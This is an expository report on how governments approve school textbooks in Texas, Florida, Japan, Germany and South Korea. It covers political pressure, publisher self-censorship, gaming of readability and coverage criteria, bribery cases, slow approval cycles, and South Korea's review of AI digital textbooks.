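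The agency has a reason to support Bluebonnet, its own textbook series, even if everyone involved is honest, because a rejection would waste its money and embarrass its leaders. Private publishers compete with Bluebonnet under scoring guides that the agency's staff drafted. When Bluebonnet later needed thousands of corrections, the state had no penalty in place for its own mistakes.

### What publishers remove on their own

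A publisher that drops a sentence before submitting a book usually leaves no public trace, unlike in the cases above. The habit is common among German publishers, and Germans call it "die Schere im Kopf", the scissors in the head. According to Stöber, some authors regarded the result as censorship. They had to give up statements, judgements or pictures and rewrite whole passages, and sometimes feared for the entire book.

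Publishers may react even to people with no formal part in the review. In 1955 a conservative Japanese party issued a pamphlet on "dreadful textbooks" that linked the teachers' union to the Communist Party. Many people dismissed it as raving, but publishers recalled the books it criticized and quietly stopped using left-wing authors, according to *Pushing Paper* (Nguyen, 2011), a thesis on Japan's textbook council. Nozaki and Selden (2009), in *Japanese Textbook Controversies, Nationalism, and Historical Memory*, count this as the first of three major nationalist attacks on textbooks since World War II.

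In Texas in 2002, publishers made many of their changes before the board asked for any. One replaced "millions of years" with "over time" in a passage on glaciers, to avoid contradicting the biblical account of creation. Another deleted a statement that the Quran encourages honesty, giving and love. Hispanic groups had asked for more Latino heroes, so the pressure did not all come from one side. Manzo quotes the textbook critic Gilbert Sewall, who called the changes "minor and cosmetic". He was probably right about most pages, but replacing a scientific date to suit a religious belief is more than cosmetic.

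The clearest example comes from Studies Weekly, which publishes short lessons for young children. Its first-grade lesson on Rosa Parks, whose arrest in 1955 led to a boycott of segregated buses in Alabama, had explained that the law required African Americans to give up their seats if a white person wanted to sit down. For Florida's review in 2022, staff wrote a version that left out the law and gave only "the color of her skin" as the reason Parks had to move. An updated version gave no reason and said only that she "was told to move to a different seat".

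Florida's law did not require the company to remove the mention of race. As Snopes quotes it, the law forbids instruction that compels pupils to believe they are personally responsible, and must feel guilt, for what others of their race did in the past. A lesson can say that a law discriminated against Black passengers without telling any child to feel guilty. The company said that the state had given no guidance on interpreting the law, and that some of its staff had "severely overreacted" and bypassed its checks in the last hours before the deadline. It restored the mention of race. Najarro reports that Florida said it had not adopted the product because the company submitted incorrect files.

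Nobody has produced evidence that a Florida official asked for the change. The company's account is plausible, though it had an interest in blaming both the state and a few employees. Under a vague law, an editor risks little by leaving out a fact but may lose the company a sale by including it. Florida districts must spend half of their state money for materials on approved products, so a refusal by the state is expensive for a publisher even though districts can buy other books with the rest.

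The public learned about the drafts because a campaign group, the Florida Freedom to Read Project, obtained them. PEN America, which campaigns for free expression, shared the samples but couldn't determine which new version the company had officially submitted. Most drafts never become public, so we can't tell how common such cuts are.

It is unclear how far one state's political demands affect textbooks sold elsewhere. In 2002 publishers generally said that separate editions for Texas, California and Florida were uneconomical, so one of those states' versions usually became the national one. In 2023 McGraw Hill said that changes to its Florida books would not affect those it sold in other states. If other companies do the same, Florida's rules are less likely to affect pupils elsewhere than they would have been twenty years earlier. California's governor was not convinced, and in May 2023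 his office requested records from Florida and from publishers to find out which companies had complied with Florida's rules. A publisher could now face political trouble in one state for satisfying another.

### When should politicians decide?

No board can keep politics out of textbooks, because somebody has to choose how much time pupils spend on slavery, patriotism or climate change, and historians and scientists have no special right to make that choice for everyone. Supporters of the Texas board told the House Research Organization that elected members answer to the public, while the education commissioner answers to the governor. In their view, states that replaced elected boards with political appointees had taken away the public's say in public education. The ruling against Chiras makes this argument more important, because if textbooks are the state's own speech and courts will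 seldom intervene, voters are the main people who can correct a board that abuses its power.

Critics say that elected members overrule people who know more than they do. Texas Freedom Network's *Textbook Censorship* accuses the board's far-right members of dismissing experts and putting their personal views into books on evolution, slavery and the separation of church and state. The network is a campaign group and picks examples that suit its case, but the Chiras vote supports part of its complaint. University reviewers had checked the book and accepted the publisher's answers, and the board gave no formal reason for disagreeing.

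Elections are also an imprecise way to hold board members accountable. A voter who likes a member's views on school funding may never hear about a vote on an environmental science book, and residents of a small state whose schools use the Texas edition cannot vote in Texas. Elections can also undo an approval after publishers have spent money on the textbooks, as happened to South Korea's AI textbook companies when a new government took office.

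Political control is easiest to defend when politicians decide openly, before publishers start writing, what pupils should learn, and hardest to defend when they decide what is true. Voters can reasonably want more lessons on free enterprise, but whether Unit 731 experimented on prisoners doesn't depend on what they want. Chiras's claim about economic growth falls between these cases because it combines evidence about causes with a judgement about how people ought to live. A board could fairly have asked him to present it as disputed.

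Better-worded rules would have prevented some of these disputes, whoever sat on the board. If Texas had written "80%" instead of "most", publishers would have known what to supply. A definition of factual error that excluded omissions would have made it harder to reject Chiras's book for factual error, and a Florida rule with examples of permitted lessons might have saved the Rosa Parks passage. Better wording would have done little about Bluebonnet, where the problem was who owned the books and who filled an empty seat. Florida's mathematics review had both problems, because the state gave examiners a vague prohibition and would not explain how it had chosen them. Japan's 2014 rule is precise, but it gives the cabinet the final decision, so only changing who may set the official view would make it less political.

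Replacing politicians with appointed experts would not be enough either, because experts who answer to nobody can be as hard to correct as politicians. After World War II, American occupation officials wanted to keep nationalism out of Japanese schools, and they helped create a council that could resist outside pressure. Nguyen argues that this independence later protected the council from critics when it approved a nationalist history book.

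Requiring boards to give reasons would help under either arrangement. If the Texas board had had to name the passage and criterion behind each rejection, Chiras's publisher could have answered the objection or corrected the page, and voters could have judged whether it was fair. This requirement would not affect the sentences that publishers cut before they submit a book. To address those cuts, a board would have to say in advance what it allows as well as what it forbids.

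## How do publishers game or corrupt the review?

Publishers game or corrupt a review when they meet the letter of a criterion, or influence the people who apply it, without providing the quality the criterion stands for. A publisher that cuts a sentence to please a board is at least giving the board what it wants. Writing a book to fit a formula is legal, but paying a member of a selection committee may be a crime. These two practices need different remedies, because improving a criterion does not stop bribery, and an honest examiner can still apply a bad criterion.

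### Short sentences and easy scores

For much of the twentieth century, American states and districts wanted evidence that a book suited its grade, and many accepted a readability score. A readability formula estimates how difficult a text is from things anyone can count, usually the length of the sentences and the difficulty of the words. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, which researchers developed for the US Navy in 1975, gives the result as a school grade:

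grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "Because the river flooded each spring, the farmers built their houses on the hill" has 14 words and 19 syllables, so its reading grade is 5.9. An editor who needs a lower score can drop "because" and split the sentence in two: "The river flooded each spring. The farmers built their houses on the hill." The average sentence then has 6.5 words, and the grade falls to 2.4. But a child now has to work out that the farmers built on the hill because of the floods, which the original stated. A child who knows little about rivers may read the two sentences as unrelated facts.

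Difficult texts tend to have long sentences and long words, so a formula that measures these can rank books by difficulty reasonably well if their authors ignored it. It becomes unreliable when authors write to it, because they can change the score without making the ideas easier. Other formulas have the same weakness. The Dale–Chall formula counts words that are missing from a list of familiar ones, so an editor can improve a book's score by replacing an exact term with a familiar but vague one.

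Davison and Kantor (1982), in *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts*, compared texts with versions that editors had simplified for weaker readers. The editors had often split complex sentences and removed the connecting words, so readers had to infer how the ideas were related.

Such criticism weakened the formulas' influence but did not end their use. The Common Core State Standards, which most states adopted starting in 2010, keep a numerical score but combine it with a person's judgement of the text and of the pupils who will read it. Publishers gain less from splitting up sentences to suit a formula if a person also has to read the text.

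### Every topic in a line or two

Harriet Tyson-Bernstein described a related problem in *A Conspiracy of Good Intentions* (1988), her book on American textbook adoption. States checked books against long lists of required topics, so publishers named every topic but explained few of them, a practice that became known as "mentioning". A history book might give a treaty one sentence, with its date and signatories but not the dispute behind it, and an examiner checking for the treaty would still find it.

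Publishers have another reason to do this when they sell one book in several states. Suppose three states each require 100 topics, 60 common to all three and 40 required by that state alone. A book for all three must cover 60 + 3 × 40 = 180 topics. In 600 pages, a book for one state could give each topic six pages, but the shared book could give each only about three and a third.

Edutopia's *A Textbook Example of What's Wrong with Education* (2004), also known as "The Muddle Machine", describes how former schoolbook editor Tamim Ansary's company developed a completely new language arts program. The editors listed every topic and skill in all the competing textbooks and removed the duplicates. The resulting list became the core of the new program. Any topic that one publisher had added to satisfy a state could therefore spread to its rivals, and nobody had much reason to take it out.

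Most approval rules set only a minimum for content, so they do nothing to discourage publishers from mentioning many topics briefly. According to Stöber, Baden-Württemberg's 2007 regulation restricted textbooks to the compulsory core curriculum. A rule like this leaves more room for each topic, but it also excludes useful material that the curriculum's writers did not think of.

### Tables of page numbers

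A publisher usually supplies a table to show that a book covers the curriculum, listing each standard beside the pages that are supposed to teach it. The table saves the examiner a search, but it also lets the publisher choose which pages the examiner looks at first. Ansary wrote in Edutopia that editors spent hundreds of hours on state objectives, trying to decide whether a book could "arguably be said to support each objective", which is a much weaker test than whether the book teaches the objective well.

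After California rewrote its standards in the 1990s, publishers produced new books that repeated the state's wording without always following its content guidelines, according to the Center for Education Reform's *The Textbook Conundrum* (2001). The paper's main example is reading, where it found only a little of the phonics the state wanted. The center is an advocacy group that wanted more phonics, so it may have judged the books by a strict standard.

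*How Well Aligned Are Textbooks to the Common Core Standards in Mathematics?* (Polikoff, 2015) is a more systematic comparison of the content of fourth-grade mathematics books with the standards. It found that books sold as matching the Common Core gave too much weight to memorization and routine procedures, and too little to more demanding work. A coverage table would not reveal this, because a page of multiplication exercises and a page explaining why multiplication works can both be listed beside the same standard.

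The detailed rules in the 2006 Texas handbook were a partial defence against gaming. The state's newer quality rubric and EdReports' reviews go further because examiners judge the lessons themselves, but this takes far more time than checking page numbers. These reviews also lead publishers to focus on the scoring guide, which they can study in advance just as they studied the standards.

### Borrowed names and careful answers

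A well-known author's name makes a book look reliable, whether or not that person wrote it. On one of Ansary's first projects, he overheard his boss say, "The books are done and we still don't have an author!" Editors at his company looked for rising academics and influential consultants to sign as authors of books that other people were already putting together.

The Center for Education Reform gives two examples of publishers citing experts who had not seen the material. A physical science textbook named Anthea Maton as its lead author, although she had only done some consulting and supplied material for an earlier series. In California, the publisher Scott Foresman claimed to have taken the advice of the biologist Stan Metzenberg while correcting its science books. Metzenberg denounced the company in a letter to state officials.

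Metzenberg could object because he learned what the company had said about him. Japan's anonymous examination copies are a more dependable defence, but they do not help the teachers who later choose among the books, because the covers then show the names again.

Publishers also learn to satisfy critics at public hearings without discussing what they really want. Ansary recalled a complaint that the outline of a girl's underwear showed through her dress in a photograph of a windy beach. The publisher answered that it was her bathing suit. When somebody complained that a family at a dinner table looked like Arabs, the publisher said they were Armenian. Both answers worked. In the second case, the publisher avoided an argument by accepting that an Arab family would have been a problem, and the board never had to decide whether the objection was a legitimate reason to change a book.

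### The book trust and the scandal of 1902

In 1890, four large American publishers combined their schoolbook businesses to form the American Book Company, which sold most of the country's schoolbooks. Around 1900, critics called it the "book trust" and accused its agents of bribing school officials and interfering in the election or appointment of people who chose books. Smaller publishers used agents too, and they had good reason to spread stories about their largest rival, so not every accusation deserves belief.

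States responded by fixing maximum prices, moving the choice of textbooks from local boards to a state commission, or, as Kansas did from 1913, printing schoolbooks themselves. A state commission is easier to watch than hundreds of local boards. But a statewide decision is worth far more to a publisher, which can therefore afford to spend more on influencing it.

From 1886, Japan's education ministry authorized elementary textbooks, and a committee in each prefecture chose one set for all its schools. Publishers competed for the committees' votes, and in December 1902 prosecutors began arresting people for bribery. They investigated well over a hundred people, including prefectural governors, school inspectors and headteachers.

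The government changed the law in 1903, and from the following year elementary schools had to use textbooks written by the state. Publishers were no longer competing to have their books chosen, so they had no reason to offer bribes. The change also gave the government complete control over what the books taught, and in the 1930s and 1940s the government used them to teach militarism. Some officials and politicians had wanted state textbooks before the scandal, so the arrests may have been as much an opportunity to change the law as a reason for changing it.

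### School officials as authors

Stöber reports that in 1897 the writer Tews complained that German publishers recruited school administrators as editors and authors so that their books would meet the authorities' wishes from the start. Tews also said that publishers with good connections could get a book approved before it was printed, and so before the public could criticize it, and that some examiners did not know the subjects they were judging.

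An examiner may hesitate to criticize a textbook written by a superior, and the official who wrote it earns money if it passes. Stöber concluded that approval under these conditions distorted competition, because quality was no longer the main reason a publisher succeeded. An official may still be an excellent author, and one who knows the curriculum can help a publisher follow it.

Japan now has detailed rules against such conflicts in local selection. In a 2023 notice to prefectural boards of education, the education ministry (MEXT) excluded publishers' staff and their close relatives from studying or recommending books, along with anyone who had written or edited a textbook or teacher's guide. It also considered people unsuitable if a publisher had consulted them individually. The exclusion covers anyone with a direct interest in seeing a particular book rejected, such as a rival's author.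 The ministry and the publishers' association send the boards lists of authors and helpers, so the boards don't have to rely only on what people disclose.

### Cash for opinions

Japanese publishers want teachers' views before finishing a book, and the ministry agrees that good textbooks need teachers' experience. But teachers also help choose the books. The publisher may not show a book to outsiders while the ministry is examining it, so showing it to teachers in a private meeting breaks the rules even if they discuss only grammar exercises.

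An early case involved Fuso, which published a history book that critics accused of glossing over Japan's colonial rule and wars. The Japan Times (2005) reported that Fuso gave drafts to boards of education and teachers more than eight months before its textbooks were approved. The company said it wanted to gather opinions, and the ministry still approved the books.

Ten years later the ministry found that publishers were paying for such opinions. In August 2014 Sanseido had invited 11 junior high school principals from 11 prefectures to a Tokyo hotel to discuss an English textbook that the ministry was still examining. It paid each of them an "editing fee" of ¥50,000, roughly $400, and covered their travel, rooms and meals. Five of the principals later took part in choosing books for local schools, according to The Japan Times (2015). The ministry found that Sanseido had not urged the principals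 to choose its book, but still gave the company a written warning because the payments cast doubt on the fairness of the selection.

Other publishers had done the same as Sanseido. The Japan Times (2016) reported that Tokyo Shoseki, the country's largest textbook publisher, had held a similar meeting at a Nagoya hotel in 2010 and paid about 30 English teachers ¥10,000 each. The ministry then told all the publishers of elementary and junior high textbooks to investigate themselves. Twelve of the 22 had shown books under examination to more than 5,000 teachers and local officials, and most of the twelve had offered money, according to The Japan Times (2016). According to Nara Prefecture, publishers other than Sanseido had reportedly paid 3,996 people.

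It is much harder to tell whether the money changed any choices. Nara confirmed payments to 80 of its teachers, 30 of whom had studied textbooks for the local selection. In two cases, schools then switched to a different publisher's book. Kawasaki City confirmed that 72 people had seen the books and received money, including 13 who could have influenced the selection. It found no effect on the result, but it was investigating its own staff and decisions, and a teacher who felt grateful to a publisher might not know whether this had affected a recommendation. Comparing how often areas switched to a publisher when it had paid their teachers and when it had not would give better evidence than either inquiry.

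The publishers' association had its own rules against giving cash or goods to people involved in selection. In June 2016 Taishukan, which publishes English textbooks, admitted that its staff had given free classroom materials to high schools that agreed to use its books. Its president had headed the association since February. The Japan Times (2016) reports that the company distributed about 1,500 sets costing ¥290 each, or about ¥435,000 in total, and said its employees had acted on their own. The sum was small, but the association could hardly enforce its rules convincingly while its president's company was breaking them.

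MLex's *JFTC to issue warnings to nine school textbook publishers over payments, gifts* (2016) reported that Japan's Fair Trade Commission planned to warn nine publishers that their payments and gifts could violate antitrust law. In July the education ministry ordered two publishers to examine their dealings with teachers, according to MLex's *Japanese education ministry orders publishers to file reports on deals with teachers* (2016).

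### A bribe of ¥64,343

The practice continued after the warnings and the publishers' new code of conduct. In 2020 the principal of a junior high school in Fujiidera, near Osaka, sat on the city's textbook selection committee. According to the court's judgment, the principal told a publisher's employee which teachers would probably study the books and what their confidential reports contained. In July a director of the company and others rewarded the principal with ¥30,000 in cash, plus meals and entertainment.

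Nagoya's board of education identifies the publisher as Dainippon Tosho and records that, in March 2019, the company also paid for a director and an employee to dine with another Fujiidera principal and a member of the city's board of education. The junior high principal received a suspended 18-month sentence, which covered both bribery and an unrelated fraud, and had to forfeit ¥64,343. A place on a selection committee can be worth a great deal to a publisher, but this one obtained inside information for about the price of a few textbooks for each pupil in one class.

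The ministry went beyond a warning this time. In March 2023, MEXT announced that it had notified an unnamed publisher of its plan to refuse the company's books in three junior high subjects because the company had given selectors free meals and other benefits. The penalty may not have taken effect, since MEXT's summary of that year's results counted only one refused book, in technology.

In a March 2025 notice to publishers, MEXT explained that under the current rules, if a company engages in unfair conduct, its books in the subject concerned can be refused at the next review without any examination of their content. Local bodies can replace its book before the usual four years are up, and in very serious cases the government can withdraw the company's designation as a textbook publisher. The notice also limits how many sample copies publishers may send and forbids visits to selectors' homes.

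The publishers' code now bans payment for opinions on textbooks. Publishers can still pay teachers a fair fee for helping to write or edit one, but they must register those teachers, who must then stay out of the selection. This lets publishers use teachers' knowledge while making the relationship visible. Registration cannot reveal a dinner that neither side reports. In 2021, MEXT was still publishing the results of an inquiry into misconduct from 2016 or earlier by another publisher, Daiichi Gakushusha.

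Rejecting a book without examining it can also hurt schools, which may lose a good one because of what a salesperson did. The penalty is still easier to justify than ignoring the conduct, because a dishonest company would have little reason to stop if the fine were smaller than its profit from one successful selection.

### The price of entering a large market

Large American publishers have an advantage even without deception, because competing for state approval is expensive. Ansary estimated in Edutopia that a reading program for kindergarten to grade 8 could cost as much as $60 million to produce. Publishers hoped to recover that money from one successful adoption in Texas, California or Florida and earn their profit in the rest of the country. A company that was left off the approved list might have to wait six years to try again, with less money to prepare.

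The number of large publishers fell sharply. Shepherd (2019), who had long worked in the industry, recalled about 200 American textbook companies, some twenty of which had a significant market share. By 2019 only four did. The Center for Education Reform had already reported in 2001 that four publishers controlled 70% of the industry. Ansary counted 22 major reading programs in 1974 and five or six in 2004, and even these were less independent than they appeared. A freelance editor once sent Ansary lessons from three competing companies, all of which Ansary had written, and asked him to write a better one.

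State approval probably contributed to this, but it was not the only cause. Publishers also bought one another for ordinary commercial reasons. Japan still had 22 publishers of elementary and junior high textbooks in 2016, despite a stricter review. A Japanese publisher can submit a book for one subject and sell it to any selection district that wants it. In the United States, the cost is high partly because states came to expect workbooks, tests and teacher's guides for a whole range of grades.

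A board can make entry easier. When California rewrote its standards and its list in the 1990s, it approved some smaller publishers with well-regarded books for the first time, according to the center. Ansary proposed going further by reducing the main textbook to a short core and letting teachers buy separate lessons from hundreds of small companies. None of those companies would need $60 million, but a state would have many more products to review.

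Publishers can also avoid choosing between states by printing a different edition for each, which lets them tell each board what it wants to hear. Goldstein (2020), writing in The New York Times, compared American history textbooks from the same publishers in California and Texas and found hundreds of differences. In one book, the California edition had a note beside the Second Amendment explaining that courts had allowed some regulation of guns, while the Texas edition had a blank space there.

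They also make mistakes harder to track. The center found that some publishers had prepared booklets of corrections for faulty textbooks but sent them only to people who had noticed the errors and complained. Other states that had bought the same books did not automatically receive the booklets. A state that relies on its neighbour's careful examiners therefore needs to know whether it has bought the book they examined, and whether the publisher has passed on the errors they found.

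## What happens when knowledge changes faster than the approval cycle?

A textbook can be accurate when a board approves it and wrong a year later because a law changes, a capital gets a new name, or scientists settle a question. How long pupils keep reading the old version depends on the approval cycle, how long schools keep their copies, and whether the publisher is allowed to change the book between approvals.

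### Cycles on paper and in practice

In 2002, Texas law called for a full review of the textbooks in each main subject at least every six years. The state usually extended publishers' six-year contracts by two years, so the House Research Organization put the real cycle at eight years. On that schedule, the social studies books that the board approved in November 2002 should have been replaced by about 2010. The board did not approve new ones until November 2014, according to KBIA's radio report *Texas Hits The Books* (2014).

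The next gap between reviews is longer still. The contracts for the 2014 books were due to end in August 2023, but the board had approved no replacements. The Texas Education Agency's *January-February 2023 Committee on Instruction Item 6* (2023) recommended renewing them until 2027, which used all four of the extra years that publishers had to accept. Under the agency's *IMRA Multi-Year Plan*, the state will next review social studies books in 2029, for classrooms in 2030–31. The planned eight years between reviews became twelve and then fifteen.

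Japan follows its schedule much more closely. A textbook is normally written, authorized, selected locally and first used in successive years. Under the rules that MEXT administers, local bodies must choose elementary and junior high books by 31 August of the year before use. They usually keep the books for four years, and can drop them sooner only in exceptional cases, such as when the publisher stops printing them. High schools may choose again every year, but according to MEXT's schedule, the ministry examines new books for each group of grades only about every four years, so a school that wants a more recent book may not find one.

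Some authorities put an expiry date on approvals, which makes somebody look at the book again even if the curriculum has stayed the same. Stöber found that every approval in Brandenburg in 2010 ran for five years and that the publisher could apply to renew it. The current Texas rules, the Texas Education Agency's *Chapter 67. State Review and Approval of Instructional Materials* (2026), let the board remove a book from its list if the curriculum standards change, but they have no equivalent rule for a change in the facts.

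Either method can leave an old book in the classroom. A Texas district can't spend its state entitlement on new copies of a removed product, but the rules do not require it to throw away the copies it has. Bavarian schools could keep using a book that was no longer on the approved list until their copies wore out.

### How old can a fact be when a pupil reads it?

By the time schools replace a textbook, its contents can be as old as the time the publisher took to write it, plus the time the authorities took to review it and get it into schools, plus the years it was in use. The table gives the dates for one of the 2002 Texas social studies books and for a Japanese junior high book that the ministry examined in fiscal 2023.

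| Stage | Texas social studies book | Japanese junior high book |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher starts writing | March 2000 | About April 2022 |
| Publisher submits the book | April 2002 | About April 2023 |
| Board or ministry decides | November 2002 | By March 2024 |
| First pupils use it | August 2003 | April 2025 |
| Replacement is due in schools | August 2015 | April 2029 |

Suppose an author checked a fact just before the publisher submitted the book. In Texas, the first pupils read it 16 months after that check, and the last read it 13 years after, in spring 2015. In Japan, the first pupils read it two years after the check, and the last will read it almost six years after. If the author instead checked the fact when starting to write, the longest gap rises to 15 years in Texas and almost seven in Japan.

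These sums hold only if nobody updated the fact during that time and Texas districts used their books until the replacements arrived. The Texas publisher may have started later than March 2000, when the board issued its call for books, and the Japanese dates for writing and submission are approximate.

The Japanese book is older when it reaches its first pupils, partly because local selection takes most of a year. But it is much less outdated by the time schools replace it, because they do so after four years instead of twelve. Review, correction and printing took only 16 months of the Texas book's 13 years. If the state had halved that time, the oldest fact would have been eight months younger.

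The books approved in 2014 will become even more outdated. If publishers submitted them seven months before the vote, as in 2002, any copies still in use in spring 2030 will contain 16-year-old text. Without updates, a government textbook from that set omits the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage and every presidential election from 2016 onwards.

A long cycle also makes a mistake at the time of the vote more serious. In 2014 a critic from the National Center for Science Education found that draft books from Pearson and McGraw-Hill presented scientists as divided over whether humans cause climate change. Both companies revised the passages before the board voted. If nobody had complained, the passages could have stayed in the books until the next full review, fifteen years later. The long wait may help explain why publishers were still sending in changes on the morning of the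 vote.

### Books that were out of date in their first year

In November 2025 the publisher Nihon Bunkyo Shuppan (2025) sent schools a list of changes to a junior high civics book that pupils had been using since April. One sentence in the book said the government had decided to merge the health insurance card with the national identity card in 2024. The merger had taken place in December 2024, before pupils started using the book. The company listed this sentence and several charts separately from its misprints and explained that they were not errors. That was reasonable, because the sentence had been true when the ministry examined it.

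A high school civics book from Teikoku Shoin had a similar problem. It told pupils that the age of adulthood "will be lowered" to 18, and the 2023 version changed this to "was lowered". The new age had taken effect in April 2022, at the start of the previous school year. The publisher also replaced the Russian-derived name of Ukraine's capital with the Ukrainian one, as the Japanese foreign ministry had done.

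A teacher can correct such details in a sentence, but larger events need new material. Under an emergency procedure Texas had in 2002, the board could call for new books without the usual 24 months' notice in "extraordinary circumstances". The board's critics accepted that the attacks of September 2001 might justify this, since pupils could need material on terrorism. On the normal timetable, new social studies books reached classrooms almost two years after the attacks. But the board's supporters argued that the prospect of approving "unsuitable books" was also extraordinary and allowed the board to impose new requirements on publishers. If an emergency procedure doesn't define an emergency, a board can use it to avoid its own deadlines.

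### Changing an approved book

Japan has two kinds of correction request, and the minister must approve both. According to MEXT's guidance, publishers must correct misprints, false statements, and statements that have become clearly false because circumstances changed, such as the consumption tax rate or a town's name. They must also change passages that events have made a hindrance to learning, such as a photograph of someone who has since been involved in a crime.

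The second kind of change is optional. A publisher may add recent statistics, replace a picture of the Rio Olympics with one of the Tokyo games, or improve a confusing layout. It must add the year of death when a writer dies, but may choose whether to add the name of a Japanese scientist who wins a Nobel Prize. Optional changes cannot alter the book's basic structure. A discovery that needs a new paragraph might therefore get into the next printing, while one that makes a whole chapter obsolete would probably have to wait for the next authorization.

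In compulsory education these corrections reach pupils fairly quickly, because the state buys new copies every year, so the next class can have the corrected printing. Pupils who already have the book depend on their teacher for the corrections, and Nihon Bunkyo Shuppan asked teachers in its notice to allow for the changes in their lessons.

The ministry also publishes a count of the misprints that publishers corrected after delivering books to schools. MEXT's May 2026 list, which excludes updates, has 11 corrections in eight elementary books and another 11 in a single junior high history book from Tokyo Shoseki. A low number could mean that a publisher proofread carefully or that it stopped looking for errors, but the list at least lets schools compare books after approval as well as before.

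Texas has one procedure for all content changes, large or small. The publisher explains the change to the education commissioner, supplies an electronic sample, and certifies that the new text is accurate and still covers the standards. The agency posts the proposal online for at least 30 days, and the board must approve it before it reaches schools. If the publisher wants to substitute a new edition, the public gets 60 days and the publisher must show again where the book covers each standard. The board can fine a publisher that delivers unapproved changes or remove the product from the list.

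The state's own Bluebonnet lessons show how this works for minor edits. An agency spokesperson told The Texas Tribune (2026) that some of the 4,200 changes were improvements suggested by teachers, and that the total was so large because the board had to approve every edit individually. Members postponed the vote from January to February to read them, so corrections to answers that everyone agreed were wrong had to wait along with the disputed changes. After the vote, the agency had 30 days to update the online version and began replacing printed books.

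Bavaria tried to prevent such delays. Under the rules Stöber described in 2010, a publisher of a revised edition had to report only what differed from the previous one. The ministry checked the list and could order a full examination or refuse approval if the changes were substantial or the curriculum had changed. If it did not notify the publisher of either decision within six months, the new edition counted as approved.

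A change that officials never get round to reviewing therefore stays out of the book in Texas, whereas in Bavaria it went in. The Bavarian rule protects publishers and pupils from a slow ministry, but it also lets a busy ministry approve text that nobody there has read. The rule suits corrections to dates and figures better than new chapters, though six months is a long time to wait to correct a misprint if the ministry does not answer sooner.

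### Who pays for a fresh book?

Long cycles persist partly because they save money. If a district buys an $80 textbook and uses it for eight years, it pays $10 a year per copy. Replacing the book every four years would reduce the maximum age of its facts by four years but double the annual cost. Baden-Württemberg's 2007 regulation required textbooks to be sturdy enough for about five years of use, so that several classes could share the cost of one copy. Any misprints remain for all those classes unless somebody corrects them by hand.

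Texas tries to avoid this choice by forbidding publishers to charge the state or districts for updates. That protects school budgets, but publishers must pay to prepare each change and get it approved, and they earn nothing extra from it. A publisher will still fix an embarrassing mistake, but it has less reason to rewrite an adequate page when historians learn more.

Revisions can also introduce new errors. The Texas State Board of Education's *June 23, 2026 Committee of the Full Board Item 1* (2026) dealt with publishers that had failed to make required corrections after the November 2025 vote, or had introduced errors while making them. Staff proposed that these publishers face fines or removal from the list if they did not finish the work by 31 July or before the materials reached pupils, whichever came first. The agency would have missed both problems if it had accepted the publishers'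 word that the corrections were finished.

### Has annual review made Texas faster?

Texas has shortened the approval cycle for the subjects it now reviews every year. Products submitted in response to the Texas Education Agency's September 2025 call can enter classrooms in the 2027–28 school year. That is about 23 months, compared with 41 months for the social studies books of 2002. All of the reduction came before the board's vote, which still takes place in November for the following school year, as it did in 2002.

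The shorter notice probably suits publishers adapting an existing product. A company starting from nothing would have to write a course in a few months. But it can now try again the next year, if the agency has room, instead of waiting for the subject's next turn.

Other subjects have to wait, since the agency adds a few each year and each needs its own quality rubric first. Science and social studies do not enter review until 2029. Denton ISD, a school district north of Dallas, still uses its own review process for subjects without a state list.

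Social studies has gained little so far. The previous standards date from 2010, and books written for them reached classrooms five years later. The board adopted new standards for kindergarten to grade 8 on 26 June 2026, and Education Week reports that they take effect in 2030–31, four years later. It adopted the remaining high school standards at a meeting that ended on 4 September, according to the American Historical Association's *Support Honest History in Texas Public Schools*. The Texas State Board of Education (2026) says the new standards teach history in chronological order. Publishers can hardly meet that requirement with a few updates to a book from 2014, so most will have to write new books. Not all of the four-year wait is due to the review, since the board also decided to phase in the changes.

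California continued to adopt books separately for each subject, and its timetable slipped too. Rauf (2025), in *California and Texas*, reports that the pandemic and then a dispute over teaching methods delayed the state's mathematics adoption by several years. The state replaced its 2013 mathematics framework in 2023 and planned to approve matching books in November 2025. Thirteen districts had recently bought new mathematics materials without waiting for the list of approved books. Jeff Livingston, whose organization counted them, said these districts had large sources of revenue and that not every district could afford to do the same. Most others were waiting for the list, so the delay probably left the oldest books in the districts with the least money.

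## What happened when textbook authorities had to judge AI products?

A publisher needs months to correct a printed textbook, but a software company can change its product overnight, and AI software can give two pupils different lessons on the same morning. South Korea authorized such software as textbooks in late 2024, but its parliament revoked that status less than a year later. Japan passed a law in June 2026 that lets textbooks include digital parts, but it has not decided whether those parts may contain AI.

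### What the Korean software was meant to do

An AI digital textbook estimates what a pupil already knows and chooses lessons to match. 윤, 박 and colleagues (2023) developed sample informatics lessons in *AI 디지털교과서 검정 체제 개선 및 개발 확산 지원 연구 보고서*, a study of how to review such products. One lesson starts with a diagnostic test, then teaches a concept, tests the pupil on it and ends with a review. The study came from the Korea Foundation for the Advancement of Science and Creativity, which examines mathematics and science textbooks for the education ministry.

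The researchers drew on knowledge space theory, which describes a pupil's knowledge as a set of mastered topics and identifies which sets are possible. Suppose pupils can add fractions with different denominators only after they have learned equivalent fractions and addition with the same denominator. Of the eight combinations of these three topics, only five are possible: none, either basic topic alone, both basic topics, or all three. If a pupil fails the hardest topic, the software can test the two basic ones and offer a lesson on whichever the pupil hasn't mastered.

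An examiner therefore has to check whether the software gives each pupil the right lesson, as well as whether the lessons are accurate. A printed book gives every pupil the same pages in the same order, but a diagnostic test of 20 questions, marked only right or wrong, has 2²⁰ possible results, or about a million. The software will treat many of them alike, but an examiner still has to find out which results lead to which lesson or trust the company's explanation.

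### A new examination and a short timetable

South Korea's education ministry (2023) admitted in *교과용도서에 관한 규정 일부개정령안*, a draft amendment to the country's textbook decree, that the existing authorization method could not examine the functions of AI products. It proposed splitting the examination into two parts. One would check the content for suitability and for errors of wording and notation, as for a printed book. The other would judge whether the technical service was suitable and reliable.

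The ministry did not define "suitable" or "reliable" in the draft. A product that runs all day without crashing is reliable in one sense, but it may still misjudge what pupils know. To check the diagnoses, examiners could give some pupils both the software's test and a longer one marked by teachers, then compare the results. Finding out whether the recommended lessons help would take an experiment in schools lasting weeks or months.

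The draft also dealt with changes after approval. The minister could already cancel a book's approval, or stop its publication for up to a year, if its content, format or paper differed from what the examiners had seen. For digital textbooks, the ministry added differences in the operating environment, the service's content and how the company ran it. An approval would therefore cover only the service the examiners had tested. But a useful improvement also changes the service, and the draft did not specify how large a change had to be before a company risked losing its approval. The draft also set no separate expiry date for these approvals, so the products, like printed books, could stay in use until the ministry replaced the curriculum.

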